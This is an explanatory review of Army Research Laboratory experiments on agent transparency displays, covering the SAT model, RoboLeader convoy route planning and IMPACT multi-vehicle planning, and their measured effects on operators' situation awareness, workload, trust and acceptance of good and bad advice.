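# Do agent transparency displays improve situation awareness, and what do they cost in workload?

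## What transparency displays show and how awareness and workload are measured

Agent transparency is the quality of an interface that lets a person understand an automated agent's intentions, performance, plans and the reasoning behind those plans. This definition is slightly reworded from *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army Research Laboratory technical report. An agent here is any automated system that plans, recommends or acts with some independence under a person's supervision, such as a ground robot, a program that reroutes a convoy, or software that assigns drones to targets. The transparency display is the part of the screen that shows the agent's actions, reasoning, predictions or uncertainty.

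Interest in these displays grew out of an old problem in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines. People who supervise automation sometimes rely on it too much and sometimes too little. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and then ran aground. The paper also describes paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. A supervisor who could see what the automation was doing, and why, ought to make fewer of these mistakes. But the supervisor also has to read the display, usually while doing something else, so experiments on transparency displays tend to measure workload along with awareness and decisions.

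### One operator and one robot

The Autonomous Squad Member is a simulated robotic mule that carries supplies for an infantry squad and finds its own way to a rally point. A person monitors it on a display while watching a virtual landscape for threats. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani, Stowers and colleagues, 2018) describes four versions of that display, each of which adds to the one before it.

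The simplest version shows Level 1 information, which covers the agent's goals, status and actions. The operator sees where the robot is, where it is heading, its remaining resources, what it has detected nearby, and its estimate of what its human squad mates are doing. Level 2 adds reasoning by showing the robot's top "motivator", the consideration behind its current plan, such as saving time or resources. Level 3 adds the robot's predictions of its resource use and arrival time. The fullest version also puts auras around some of the icons to mark uncertain information.

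Suppose the robot leaves the track and starts around the far side of a hill. With the most basic display, the operator sees the new heading and has to guess why it changed. The motivator icon narrows the guess by showing that the robot is now prioritizing saving fuel over saving time. The prediction shows how much time the detour will add, say six minutes. If the robot turned to avoid a possible obstacle, an aura around the obstacle's icon warns the operator that it may not be there.

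The boundaries between levels are not sharp. The Level 1 version of this display already included an icon for the strongest current influence on the robot's reasoning, which a stricter designer might have kept for Level 2. Because "Level 2" may mean different things in different experiments, it helps to check what each display showed.

An agent that proposes plans needs a different display from one that accompanies a squad. Chen and colleagues collect several designs for planners that manage groups of unmanned vehicles. One prototype draws a proposed route as a dashed line on the map and makes the line solid once the operator confirms it, which is Level 1 information. To show why the agent chose a vehicle, Kilgore and Voshell suggested making a vehicle's icon larger the sooner it could reach the target, and using opacity to show how well its equipment suits the task. An operator could then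 quickly see why the agent had not chosen the closest vehicle. Predictions might appear as a timeline for each vehicle or a probability that the plan will succeed, and a wide margin around a projected path can show uncertainty about whether the vehicle will follow it.

Uncertainty is the hardest of these to display. Chen and colleagues reviewed the research and called it "anything but clear" on the best method. But they suggested using ranges or confidence limits instead of single numerical probabilities, and favoring graphics over numbers. For military settings, they suggested presenting the chance of success instead of the chance of failure, because people take more risks when they think in terms of losses.

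### From Endsley's levels to the SAT model

The scheme of levels comes from a theory about people in Endsley (1995), *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, which defines situation awareness as a state of knowledge about a changing environment, with three levels. Perception is registering the elements that matter, as when an air traffic controller reads the altitudes of two aircraft. Comprehension is understanding what those elements mean together, as when the controller sees that both aircraft are heading for the same point at the same height. Projection is anticipating their state in the near future, as when the controller foresees that the aircraft will come too close in four minutes. Each level builds on the one below. Attention and working memory limit all three, and a crowded screen takes up some of both.

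Chen and colleagues based their Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model on Endsley's three levels. Level 1 information should help the operator perceive what the agent is doing, Level 2 should help the operator comprehend why, and Level 3 should help the operator project what will follow. Endsley's levels describe what a person knows, whereas the SAT levels describe what an interface displays. An operator can look at a Level 3 display and still fail to project what will follow, so experiments were needed to test whether the displays produce the intended knowledge.

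The SAT model also draws on the Beliefs, Desires, Intentions framework and on research on trust. The framework is a way of building software agents around what they take to be true, what they want to achieve and what they have committed to doing. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. They sort the grounds for trust into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does and how reliably it does it. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are now using it as intended. Lee later proposed showing operators all three, with their history, in simplified form, which the SAT model follows.

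The SAT levels also differ from Endsley's in how they depend on each other. In Endsley's model, comprehension requires perception, but an operator can use a SAT prediction without having seen the agent's reasoning. Chen and colleagues note that an operator who is short of time may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome. The experiments that followed mostly added the levels cumulatively, showing Level 1, then Levels 1 and 2, then Levels 1, 2 and 3. This design is tidy, but it tests predictions only in combination with reasoning, and on a screen that becomes fuller at each step.

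In the 2014 version of the model, the agent only informs the human. By 2018 the Army group thought this too one-sided, and Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues replaced it with a Dynamic SAT model in which information flows both ways. In their example, a planner reports which constraints it has considered. The operator has seen an intelligence report that the agent can't access, knows that one of the constraints no longer matters, and tells the agent to drop it. The operator needed the display to notice that the plan was worse than it had to be, but noticing would have helped much less without a way to reply to the agent.

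The revised model also treats the agent's goals, reasoning and projections as connected. The choice of goal determines which constraints matter and which outcomes are possible. If an expected outcome doesn't occur, the agent revisits its plan. For example, a vehicle that gets stuck in a mud puddle on its way to a sign has to make getting out its new goal. The human can intervene at any of these points. The human and the agent should also keep each other informed about who is responsible for which part of a shared task, which is called teamwork transparency. The revised model was a proposal when it was published. The experiments it drew on had tested displays through which the agent informed the human, but controls for changing the robot mule's priorities were still to come.

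### Awareness of the agent and awareness of the world

The SAT model covers a person's awareness of the agent's task, logic and expected results. Endsley's theory covers the whole situation, including terrain, enemies, weather and other people, with the agent as one element. A person can therefore know everything about a robot and still miss a sniper. For teams of people and AI systems, the webinar *Supporting Human-AI Teaming* similarly distinguishes awareness of the task, of the agent and of the teamwork between them.

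The division matters because attention is limited. A richer display may draw the operator's attention to the agent and away from everything else, so that answers about the robot improve while answers about the landscape get worse. In a chapter of the conference proceedings *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (Garland and Endsley, 1995), Endsley warned in general terms that what looks like better awareness in one area may be attention shifted from another. Her remedy was to ask about everything the operator needs to know, not just the feature under test. An experiment that asks operators only about what the transparency display shows can establish that they read it, but not that they understood their situation better.

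### Three ways to measure awareness

Endsley's own method, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), uses freeze probes. The experimenter stops the simulation at an unpredictable moment, blanks the displays and asks the operator questions drawn at random from a larger set. The simulation resumes after a fixed time. Endsley advised against freezing in the first three to five minutes, so that the operator has time to build up a picture of the situation, and against freezing twice within a minute. Two-minute stops had caused no trouble, and she reported that people could still answer after five or six minutes without their memory of the situation fading.

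A pilot might have to answer the question "What is your groundspeed?" The experimenter counts the answer as correct if it falls within a preset tolerance of the true figure logged by the computer. With a tolerance of 10 miles per hour either way, for example, 410 is correct if the true speed was 402. A skipped question counts as wrong, so pilots lose nothing by guessing. Endsley thought this was appropriate because experienced people do fall back on reasonable defaults. The experimenter then calculates the percentage of correct answers to each question for each version of the display. Endsley estimated that a comparison needs between 30 and 60 answers per question for each version.

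Some questions can't be scored against a simple log entry. Whether two aircraft are going to conflict, or what the robot's detour means for the squad, is a matter of judgement, so an expert observer with access to all the information supplies the correct answers. Collier and Follesø, in the same volume, adapted the method to nuclear control rooms and asked about trends instead of values. For example, they asked whether the level in the pressuriser, a vessel that keeps the reactor's cooling water under pressure, would rise, fall or stay the same over the next few minutes. They asked about each of 35 such plant readings in the past, present and future, which gave 105 questions. Their scoring separates operators who can tell a real trend from operators who tend to report change whatever is happening.

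Real-time probes question operators while the task continues and the display stays visible. The best known is the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which Durso and others developed in the mid-1990s. It is based on the idea that competent operators don't need to remember every fact if they know where to find it. A controller can do the job well without remembering an aircraft's call sign, for example, if a glance is enough to find it. SPAM therefore mainly measures how long operators take to answer, whereas SAGAT measures whether they answer correctly.

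Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999), in *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance*, used both procedures on twelve air traffic control instructors who handled simulated traffic in half-hour scenarios. In the SPAM condition, the controller picked up a ringing telephone line, and an experimenter read out a question, such as "Which has the lower altitude, TWA799 or AAL957?", and timed the answer. A controller who had the traffic in mind, or knew exactly where on the radar to look, answered sooner. In the SAGAT condition, a laptop beeped, the scenario froze, and the controller turned away from the radar to answer the same type of question from memory. Half the questions were about the present and half about the future, such as whether two named aircraft would become traffic for each other.

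Durso and colleagues counted the control actions that each controller had left undone when a scenario ended, as a measure of inefficiency. Controllers who did better on questions about the future left fewer actions undone, but those who did better on questions about the present left more. The researchers took this as a sign that a controller can focus too much on the present and neglect what is coming. The study had only twelve participants, but its result is a reason to be wary of averaging all awareness questions into a single score, particularly when a display mainly adds predictions.

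Self-ratings dispense with questions of fact. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, people rate their own experience on ten scales that Taylor, a British researcher, derived from aircrew's descriptions of flying. Three concern the demands of the situation: how complex it is, how variable and how unstable. Four concern the attention that the person can supply, such as concentration and spare mental capacity. The remaining three concern understanding, through the quality and quantity of information and the person's familiarity with the situation. Taylor's formula, as he gives it in Garland and Endsley's volume, takes the average rating for each group and combines them:

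SA = Understanding − (Demand − Supply)

Suppose the operator of the robot mule answers "How complex is the situation?" with a 6 out of 7, and the two other demand ratings are also 6. If supply averages 4 and understanding averages 5, the score is 5 − (6 − 4), or 3. If the enemy then goes quiet and demand falls to 3 while the other ratings stay the same, the score doubles to 6. Taylor regarded this as a merit because he thought awareness depends on matching attention to demand, but he acknowledged that critics, including Endsley, wanted awareness and demand measured separately. The formula is awkward for testing whether a display raises awareness and how much workload it adds, because the awareness score already includes part of the workload.

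These procedures measure slightly different things, and researchers still disagree about whether any of them measures awareness well enough to support firm conclusions about displays.

### Ratings, eyes and second tasks

Workload is the mental demand that a task places on a person, and researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate it. The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), published by Hart and Staveland in 1988, has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well people think they performed. After every scenario, Durso and colleagues had their controllers rate each scale by marking a cross on a 96-millimetre line from "low" to "high", with the midpoint scored as one half. In the full procedure, people also compare the scales two at a time to show which mattered most in the task, and the overall score weights them accordingly. Many researchers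 skip this step and take a plain average.

Averaging the workload ratings can hide an increase in mental demand. For example, ratings out of 100 of 70 for mental demand, 10 for physical demand, 60 for time pressure, 60 for effort, 40 for frustration and 30 for performance have a mean of 45. If reading a fuller display raises mental demand from 70 to 82 and the other ratings stay the same, the mean rises only to 47. A change that small is easy to miss among the differences between people, so it helps when a study reports mental demand separately. A rating given at the end of a run also doesn't separate the moments of highest workload from the rest of the run.

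Eye tracking uses a camera to record continuously where a person looks, for how long, and how wide their pupils are. Pupils widen slightly with mental effort, and fixations, the pauses between eye jumps, tend to lengthen when the material is hard to take in. Factors other than workload also affect both signals. A brighter screen narrows the pupils, so researchers have to match the brightness of the displays they compare, and a long fixation may come from either interest or difficulty. The record of where people looked is often more useful, since it can show whether they read the agent's reasoning and what they stopped watching to do so.

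A secondary task measures workload by how much spare mental capacity the main job leaves. While doing the main job, the operator also does something simple, such as responding to a tone or spotting figures in a video feed. If the main job takes more mental capacity, the operator responds to the extra task more slowly or less often. SPAM can also measure workload this way, because operators take longer to pick up the phone when they are busy. With the robot mule, watching the landscape for threats is already part of the job, so a display that caused people to miss more threats would be a drawback whatever workload they reported on a rating scale. But people could miss threats because they were overloaded or just because they were looking at the display, and the number of misses alone doesn't show which.

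Experiments also record how long the operator takes to decide. Longer decision times are a problem in themselves when time is short, but they are poor evidence of workload, since an operator may take longer because there is more to read or because the display shows something worth checking.

### When to accept the agent's advice

Awareness is supposed to lead to better decisions, especially about whether to follow the agent's advice. Correct use means accepting the advice when it is right, and correct rejection means overruling it when it is wrong. The opposite errors are disuse, which is rejecting good advice, and misuse, which is accepting bad advice. Both terms come from older research on automation.

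In the table, an invented agent makes the same ten recommendations, seven right and three wrong, to two invented operators. The outcomes and kinds of trust follow Chen and colleagues, but the table uses "correct use" and "correct rejection" for what they call "proper use" and "proper disuse".

| Agent's advice | Operator's decision | Outcome | Trust behind it | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
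| Right | Accepts | Correct use | Calibrated | 7 | 5 |
| Right | Overrules | Disuse | Distrust | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong | Overrules, chooses well | Correct rejection | Calibrated | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong | Accepts | Misuse | Overtrust | 3 | 1 |

Both operators made seven good decisions out of ten. Operator A accepted every recommendation and would have done so with the screen switched off. Operator B accepted 71 per cent of the good advice and 33 per cent of the bad, so B was distinguishing between them, though imperfectly. A study that reports only the share of good decisions would rate the two operators the same, and one that reports only correct use would rate A higher. Studies should therefore report correct use and correct rejection together. A display that merely makes people more willing to agree will raise correct use and lower correct rejection, while a display that helps them judge should raise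 at least one without lowering the other. If an operator rightly overrules bad advice but then picks another wrong option, the Army report counts the decision as an error.

Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust in an agent matches what the agent can do. Chen and colleagues state that a transparent interface should lower trust in an unreliable agent, so higher trust ratings with a fuller display do not by themselves show an improvement. People's behaviour can also differ from their trust ratings. According to Lee and See, trust is an attitude and reliance is an act, and factors such as time pressure or the effort of engaging the automation can make people rely on it more or less than their trust would suggest.

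Lee and See also describe temporal specificity, the degree to which trust rises and falls with the agent's capability from one moment to the next. Someone who knows that the agent is right seven times in ten may have trust that is perfectly calibrated on average and still be unable to pick out the three bad recommendations. A display that shows the reasons for a particular recommendation, or the agent's uncertainty about it, might make trust more temporally specific, which a reliability figure in a training manual cannot do.

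Chen and colleagues use "reliance" for how few sources an operator consults besides the agent, and "compliance" for how readily the operator adopts the agent's plans. The two can vary independently, since an operator may consult only the agent and still reject its plans, or may read every intelligence report and then accept them. Complacency, which means accepting an agent's output without adequate checking, combines high reliance with high compliance. In a run where the agent is right, it looks the same as good judgement.

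### Two predictions about workload

Chen and colleagues predicted in 2014 that more transparency would increase workload, because the operator has to read and process the extra information in the interface. They thought that good design could offset part of this increase, for example by combining several readings into one graphic, and they called for experiments on the question.

The opposite prediction is that transparency reduces workload, because an opaque agent creates work for the operator. When the robot turns off the track without explanation, the operator checks the map, looks for an obstacle, wonders about the fuel and may stop the robot to be safe. A display that gives the reason spares the operator that inference, and reading one icon may take less effort than working out the reason from a change of heading. Chen and colleagues also made parts of this argument in the 2014 report.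 They expected some relief when the agent calculates the odds of success for the operator, and they liked Kilgore and Voshell's icons because users would no longer have to gather the same facts from several places. They also cited earlier studies in which operators questioned an agent's actions because they could not tell what its status or reasons were.

Both predictions can be true at once. A transparency display adds reading but can reduce how much the operator has to infer, so its net effect on workload depends on how hard the agent is to figure out, how compactly the display presents the agent's reasons, and whether the operator would have tried to figure the agent out without the display. For an operator inclined to accept whatever the agent proposes, the added reasoning is only more to read. An unchanged workload score may therefore mean that the display added no work, that the extra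 reading and the saved inference cancelled out, or that operators ignored the new information.

The first experiments found different effects on decision time and workload. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues cite an experiment by Helldin and colleagues with an automated system for classifying targets in combat. Information about sensor accuracy and uncertainty led to more correct classifications, but decisions took longer and workload rose. The Army laboratory's first experiment with a planning agent found better decisions with no increase in decision time or workload.

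## Convoy route-planning experiments on showing an agent's reasoning

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments at the US Army Research Laboratory with RoboLeader, a program that plans routes for a team of vehicles and can explain its recommendations. The researchers mainly studied complacency, which they measured by how often people accepted bad advice. They predicted that showing the agent's reasoning would reduce complacency, but that adding more information would bring some of it back.

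### The task and the three displays

Each participant guided a convoy of one crewed and two uncrewed vehicles along a planned route through a simulated town. Icons on a map marked possible hazards, such as dense fog, a sniper or a roadside bomb. Messages from a commander confirmed some hazards and reported that others had cleared. When the convoy came near a hazard, RoboLeader recommended a detour, and the participant accepted or rejected it. The participant also watched camera feeds for threats and answered questions from the commander that measured the participant's awareness in real time.

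RoboLeader made six recommendations in each of three half-hour missions, and two of the six were wrong, so each person judged 12 good recommendations and 6 bad ones in total. The map and the commander's messages contained everything needed to spot the bad ones.

*Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior* (Wright, 2016), the doctoral dissertation on the same experiments, lists every message that RoboLeader sent. The simplest display showed only "Change to convoy path recommended". The second added the reason, such as dense fog in the area that the detour would avoid. The third also gave a "time of report", such as "TOR: 1", meaning that RoboLeader had received the information an hour earlier. If the commander had since reported that the fog was gone, the right answer was to reject the detour.

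These are called the advice-only, reason, and reason-and-time displays here. Wright and colleagues number them 1 to 3, but the numbers don't correspond to the SAT model's levels. The experiments were about the agent's reasoning, which is Level 2 information in that model, and none of the displays showed predicted outcomes.

Sixty people completed each experiment. They came from the University of Central Florida and the surrounding community, and their average age was 21. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a single display, with 20 people per display. Everyone trained for about an hour and a half and had to pass a test on the icons and tasks before starting.

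### Showing the reason reduced bad acceptances

In the first experiment, the map showed hazards on the original route only. People with the advice-only display accepted an average of 3.25 of the 6 bad recommendations. The average was 1.14 with the reason display (t(29.9) = −3.63, p = .001) and 2.65 with the reason-and-time display, significantly higher than with the reason alone (t(29.5) = 2.55, p = .016).

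Wright and colleagues didn't directly compare the fullest display with the advice-only display. The difference of 0.6 acceptances between them is smaller than its standard error, which is about 0.73 when calculated from the published figures. So there is no good evidence that the fullest display was better than giving no reason.

The table shows averages for both experiments, with counts of accepted and rejected advice converted to percentages. Awareness scores can be negative, and workload is the overall NASA-TLX rating.

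| Measure | Exp. 1: advice only | Exp. 1: reason | Exp. 1: reason and time | Exp. 2: advice only | Exp. 2: reason | Exp. 2: reason and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct use | 93% | 91% | 94% | 69% | 68% | 74% |
| Correct rejection | 46% | 81% | 56% | 83% | 85% | 75% |
| Decision time (seconds) | 7.6 | 7.5 | 8.1 | 10.9 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Awareness: perception | 1.4 | 0.1 | 3.9 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
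| Awareness: comprehension | 11.4 | 13.2 | 11.2 | 14.8 | 13.2 | 15.2 |
| Awareness: projection | 1.9 | 3.9 | 6.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Workload (0–100) | 64.7 | 65.2 | 60.7 | 67.0 | 62.8 | 61.5 |
| Trust (12–84) | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 | 51.0 | 51.8 | 52.0 |

In the first experiment, the reason display raised correct rejection by 35 percentage points and left correct use almost unchanged. If people had only become more suspicious of RoboLeader, they would have rejected more good advice too. Total correct decisions rose less, from 14.1 to 15.7 out of 18 (p = .053), because most of the advice was good and every group accepted nearly all of it. The display may also have helped some people more than others. Within the reason group, people who did well on a test of mentally rotating cubes made more correct decisions than those who did poorly, but the test for whether this ability changed the display's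 effect was not significant.

The improvement is surprisingly large, because the map icon already showed the hazard that RoboLeader named, so the reason display gave people very little new information. The message may have helped by putting the hazard's name directly above the window with the commander's messages, where a contradiction was easy to see. If so, the benefit came from the layout as much as from the reasoning, and the experiment didn't test the two separately.

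People with the reason display also gave RoboLeader the lowest trust ratings, significantly lower than those with the fullest display (p = .029), and rated it less usable than either other group did. Their lower trust was reasonable because the agent was wrong a third of the time. This group made the best decisions, so a designer who chose among the three displays by asking users which they liked would have rejected this display.

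### Was it complacency?

Accepting bad advice is only an indirect sign of complacency, since a person can check carefully and still get the answer wrong. It is an even weaker sign in the first experiment, because Wright and colleagues told participants nothing about the suggested route except that it was at least as safe as the original. Someone who accepted a detour around fog that had already cleared was scored as making an error, but could reasonably have thought the detour did no harm. The researchers acknowledge that participants had no strong reason to reject the alternative route.

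The researchers tried to separate complacency from honest mistakes by looking at decision times, assuming that a quick acceptance suggests little thought. This didn't work well. In the first experiment, the reason group was the fastest to accept bad advice, at 6.1 seconds compared with 8.0 in the advice-only group (p = .032). By that rule, it was the most complacent group when it accepted bad advice, even though it did so least often. In the second experiment, the reason group was the slowest to accept bad advice, at 14.4 seconds, and the researchers took these acceptances to be errors of judgement. They also point out that a short decision time can mean the decision was easy.

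A more direct test would record whether people looked at the map and the commander's messages before answering. The researchers tracked eye movements, but the technical report gives only averages over whole missions, which don't show what anyone checked before a particular decision.

### Why the time of report might have hurt

Wright and colleagues think the time of report made the message ambiguous, and that participants who were unsure how to interpret it deferred to RoboLeader. The researchers had told participants what the time meant but not how to use it. They had predicted the reversal before running the experiment, so it is less likely to be a pattern they found by searching the results. But they had expected information overload to cause it, and had also predicted a rise in workload that didn't occur.

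The message list in Wright's dissertation shows that, in the first experiment, the time of report was 1 at 15 of the 18 decision points, 2 at two and 3 at one. Six recommendations were bad, so at least three of them must have had a time of 1, as did most of the good ones. Participants therefore could not have used the time of report alone to identify which recommendations to reject.

The "TOR: 1" label could have been useful in combination with the commander's messages. A mission lasted about half an hour, so a message that arrived during it was newer than a report already an hour old. An operator who reasoned this way would trust the commander over RoboLeader. But an operator could also read the label as a sign that the information was fresh, and so as a reason to accept the detour. Someone who read it that way would see no ambiguity in the number and would sometimes be wrongly reassured.

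The individual scores suggest that people used the number in different ways. Twelve people in the first experiment made all 18 decisions correctly, and six of them had the reason-and-time display. If the number had confused everyone equally, there would probably not have been so many perfect scores. Yet most of the people who saw RoboLeader's reasons and accepted more than half of the bad advice also had this display.

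Overload is a less convincing explanation. In *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior*, a paper on eye movements and responses, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) concluded that the amount or type of information in the most transparent display probably overwhelmed people. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency's Effect On Operator Workload*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2016) linked increased effort to complacent behaviour. But in the first experiment, the most transparent display added only one number to a short message. Its users reported less time pressure and frustration than the reason group, although these differences did not meet the stricter significance threshold the researchers used for multiple tests. Their effort ratings averaged 72, compared with 71 in the reason group and 76 in the advice-only group. They also spotted as many threats as the other groups.

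The design can't show whether the number was ambiguous, falsely reassuring or distracting, because it always appeared in the same form and without guidance. Testing these explanations would require more groups, such as one trained to compare the time of report with the commander's latest message, and one shown an irrelevant number of the same length. Varying the times more, so that old information sometimes signalled bad advice, would also help.

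Correct rejection rose and then fell as the display gave more of the agent's reasoning. *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Automation Bias* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2016) also reported worse performance and more bias towards the agent when the reasoning became more transparent, but it describes the same task and shouldn't be counted as an independent replication. Because the extra item was nearly the same every time, the result is better evidence against adding poorly explained details than against detailed explanations in general.

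### A map with hazards on both routes

The second experiment, with 60 new participants, provided more information about the routes. The map now showed one hazard on the original route and two on the alternative. RoboLeader's reason listed all three and rated the weight of each in its recommendation as high, medium or low. The fullest display gave a time of report for each hazard, which now ranged from one to six hours.

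The display made no significant difference to decisions. Participants accepted an average of 1.0 bad recommendations with advice only, 0.9 with reasons and 1.5 with reasons and times. Total correct decisions were almost identical, at 13.2, 13.3 and 13.4 out of 18. Trust ratings hardly differed either.

People who got no reasons from RoboLeader still accepted fewer bad recommendations than in the first experiment, 1.0 instead of 3.25 (p < .001). Wright and colleagues see this as strong evidence that knowing more about the surroundings can reduce complacency. But the same group also rejected more good advice. Their correct use of recommendations fell from 93 to 69 per cent, and their total scores did not improve. In the group that was given reasons, total scores were significantly lower than in the first experiment (p = .003).

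The researchers recognise that the new map pushed people towards rejecting the alternative route, because it gave them two reasons to avoid it and only one to avoid the original. RoboLeader's messages were also longer and now included the weights. Because all of this changed at once, comparing the two experiments can't show whether background information makes an agent's explanations unnecessary.

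The groups also differed by chance before the experiment began. On a questionnaire meant to measure how prone people were to complacency with automation, the reason group averaged 39.1 and the advice-only group 35.0, a large gap for random assignment. Across the whole experiment, each extra point was associated with about 0.28 fewer correct decisions, so the four-point gap could have lowered the reason group's average by roughly one decision out of 18. A rough correction for this would raise that average from 13.3 to about 14.4, compared with 13.2 for advice only.

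Even that difference would be too small to establish with 20 people per group. The questionnaire also may not measure complacency, since people with high scores trusted RoboLeader less and rejected more of its good advice. But the imbalance is a reason not to conclude from the second experiment that explanations stop helping once people are well informed.

### Effects on awareness

The commander asked 18 awareness questions in each mission, six for each of Endsley's levels. The perception questions were about things the convoy had passed, such as the number of dump trucks or who was standing next to one. For comprehension, participants chose from a list of hazards to explain why they were on their current route. For projection, they rated how safe the route would be. None of the questions were about what RoboLeader was doing or how reliable it was, so they measured awareness of the world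 and the mission.

The reason display was most likely to help with the comprehension questions, because RoboLeader's message included the hazard that participants might need to select. In the first experiment, the average comprehension score was 11.4 with advice only and 13.2 with the reason, but the differences among the three displays were not significant. Perception scores were significantly higher with the fullest display than with the reason alone (p = .019). Wright and colleagues suspect that people with the fullest display watched the surroundings more because they were neglecting the route decisions. That would fit their poorer decisions, but if they had been watching more closely, they might also have detected more threats, and they didn't.

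Projection is the only case in which awareness appears to have risen with each addition to the display, but the evidence is weak until someone resolves a discrepancy in the technical report. The report gives two different sets of averages for the same scores. One set is 1.90, 3.85 and 6.15, and the other is 1.90, 3.35 and 8.10. The researchers report a significant upward trend (F = 4.35, p = .041), which matches the second set. Recalculating the trend from the first set gives an F of about 2.5, which is not significant.

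In the second experiment, none of the three awareness scores differed significantly between displays, and projection was lowest with the reason display. Comprehension scores were higher than in the first experiment for people with advice only and for those with the fullest display. The researchers attribute this to the additional information on the map. But the question allowed several answers, so the extra hazards on the map may simply have made more points available. The highest individual score was 25, compared with 18 in the first experiment.

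### Workload and decision time

Reasoning information did not significantly increase overall workload in either experiment. In the first, average NASA-TLX scores were 64.7 with advice only, 65.2 with the reason and 60.7 with the reason and time. Pupil size and the number and length of fixations didn't differ significantly either, although only 36 of the 60 participants had complete eye data.

In the second experiment, explanations may have made the job easier. Average ratings of mental demand were 84 with advice only, 77 with reasons, and 72 with reasons and times, but the trend was not quite significant. Pupils were smaller in the two groups that saw reasons (p = .045), which also suggests less mental effort. But the researchers ran many tests on workload, so one result just below .05 is not strong evidence.

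The experiments were also too small to rule out a moderate increase in workload. The researchers chose their sample size to detect medium-to-large effects. For the reason display in the first experiment, a rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in workload runs from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 9. A larger study would be needed to establish that an explanation adds less than, say, 5 points.

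Decision times barely changed in the first experiment, where the explanations were short. In the second, people took about 12.5 seconds with either of the longer messages, compared with 10.9 seconds with advice only. The overall difference was not significant (p = .083), but people took significantly longer to accept good advice when RoboLeader gave reasons (p = .018). The group with the longest messages also spotted fewer threats than the reason group (40 compared with 48, p = .052), possibly because the extra text took attention away from the cameras.

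All of these drawbacks might have been greater in a real convoy. Participants had 15 seconds to acknowledge a recommendation, but the simulation then paused until they accepted or rejected it, so they could read the explanation for as long as they liked without the vehicles moving or new threats appearing. An operator in a moving vehicle would have to read the same message while watching the road.

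## Multi-vehicle planning experiments on predictions and uncertainty

RoboLeader could explain a detour, but it never predicted route outcomes or flagged uncertain information. The Army Research Laboratory tested both additions in two experiments with another agent, which planned missions for a team of unmanned vehicles. *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reports the first experiment. *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) reports the second, which the laboratory had already presented at conferences. Participants chose better plans with fuller displays in both experiments, but they also took longer to choose in the second.

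### The IMPACT project

Both experiments were part of IMPACT (Intelligent Multi-UxV Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies), a US Department of Defense project on how one person could direct many unmanned vehicles (UxVs) on land, at sea and in the air. An IMPACT operator calls "plays", which are templates for types of missions, such as scouting a route with some number of aircraft and ground vehicles. One aim of the project was to build an agent that could recommend a play.

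The experiments are based on a design in which several programs share the planning. One picks the vehicles and sensors, another works out the routes, and a third detects departures from the plan once the vehicles are moving. The operator sees their combined output and makes the final decision.

The participants were college students who used a simplified version of IMPACT. The agent was simulated, which let the researchers quickly change how much of its reasoning the screen showed. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, the version for trained military personnel lets operators revise the constraints behind a plan and ask for more of the rationale. The students could only choose between two finished plans.

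### One mission

Each participant managed two aircraft, two ground vehicles and two boats that defended a military base. Before each mission, the participant monitored the vehicles and received four messages, such as a patrol report, an update on a vehicle's condition or a change in what the commander wanted. Two of the four were relevant to the mission. The participant then received the mission, such as dealing with an unidentified craft near the shoreline. The agent recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as a backup. The plans used different vehicles, routes and sensors, and the participant had to pick one.

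In an invented example, Plan A sends a fast boat and Plan B sends a slower aircraft with a better camera. The participant has learned from one of the messages that the commander now cares more about identifying the craft than about reaching it quickly, but the agent has no access to that message. Plan A is better based on the agent's information, but the message makes Plan B the better choice.

The first experiment compared three displays. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for the Australian defence department's research group, describes what each display added.

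The basic display showed only the plans, such as an instruction to search a certain sector with the fast boat. A participant would have to guess why the agent preferred that boat.

The reasoning display added a text box about speed, sensor coverage, the vehicles' capabilities and the environment. It also added a graphic like a pie chart, which represented these factors by the size and colour of its wedges. In the invented case, the participant would see from a large wedge for speed that the agent had favoured speed, which conflicts with the commander's message.

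The full display also marked uncertainty by making some wedges and vehicle icons transparent and adding a line to the text box, such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed". The Army group counts this as Level 3 information, which covers predictions and their uncertainty. But Bhaskara's examples are all about uncertainty, so the full display may have added few plain predictions.

Each participant completed 24 missions, eight with each display. In every set of eight, the agent's recommendation was right five times and wrong three times. The agent was wrong only when it lacked information the participant had, so an attentive participant could in principle have made every choice correctly.

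Every participant used all three displays, so a chance difference between groups, like the one in the second convoy experiment, could not favour one display. The researchers also balanced the scenarios so that no display got the easier missions. But people carry over what they learn from one display to the next. Someone who had already used the full display would know which factors to compare when using the basic one, which would make the displays look more alike than they are.

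### Better choices at no measured cost

Bhaskara gives the percentages for the reasoning and full displays and their gains over the basic display. The table's percentages for the basic display are those percentages minus the gains, and its last two rows are the percentages applied to five good and three bad recommendations.

| First experiment | Basic | Reasoning | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct use | 76% | 87% | 89% |
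| Correct rejection | 55% | 67% | 81% |
| Correct choices out of 8 | 5.5 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
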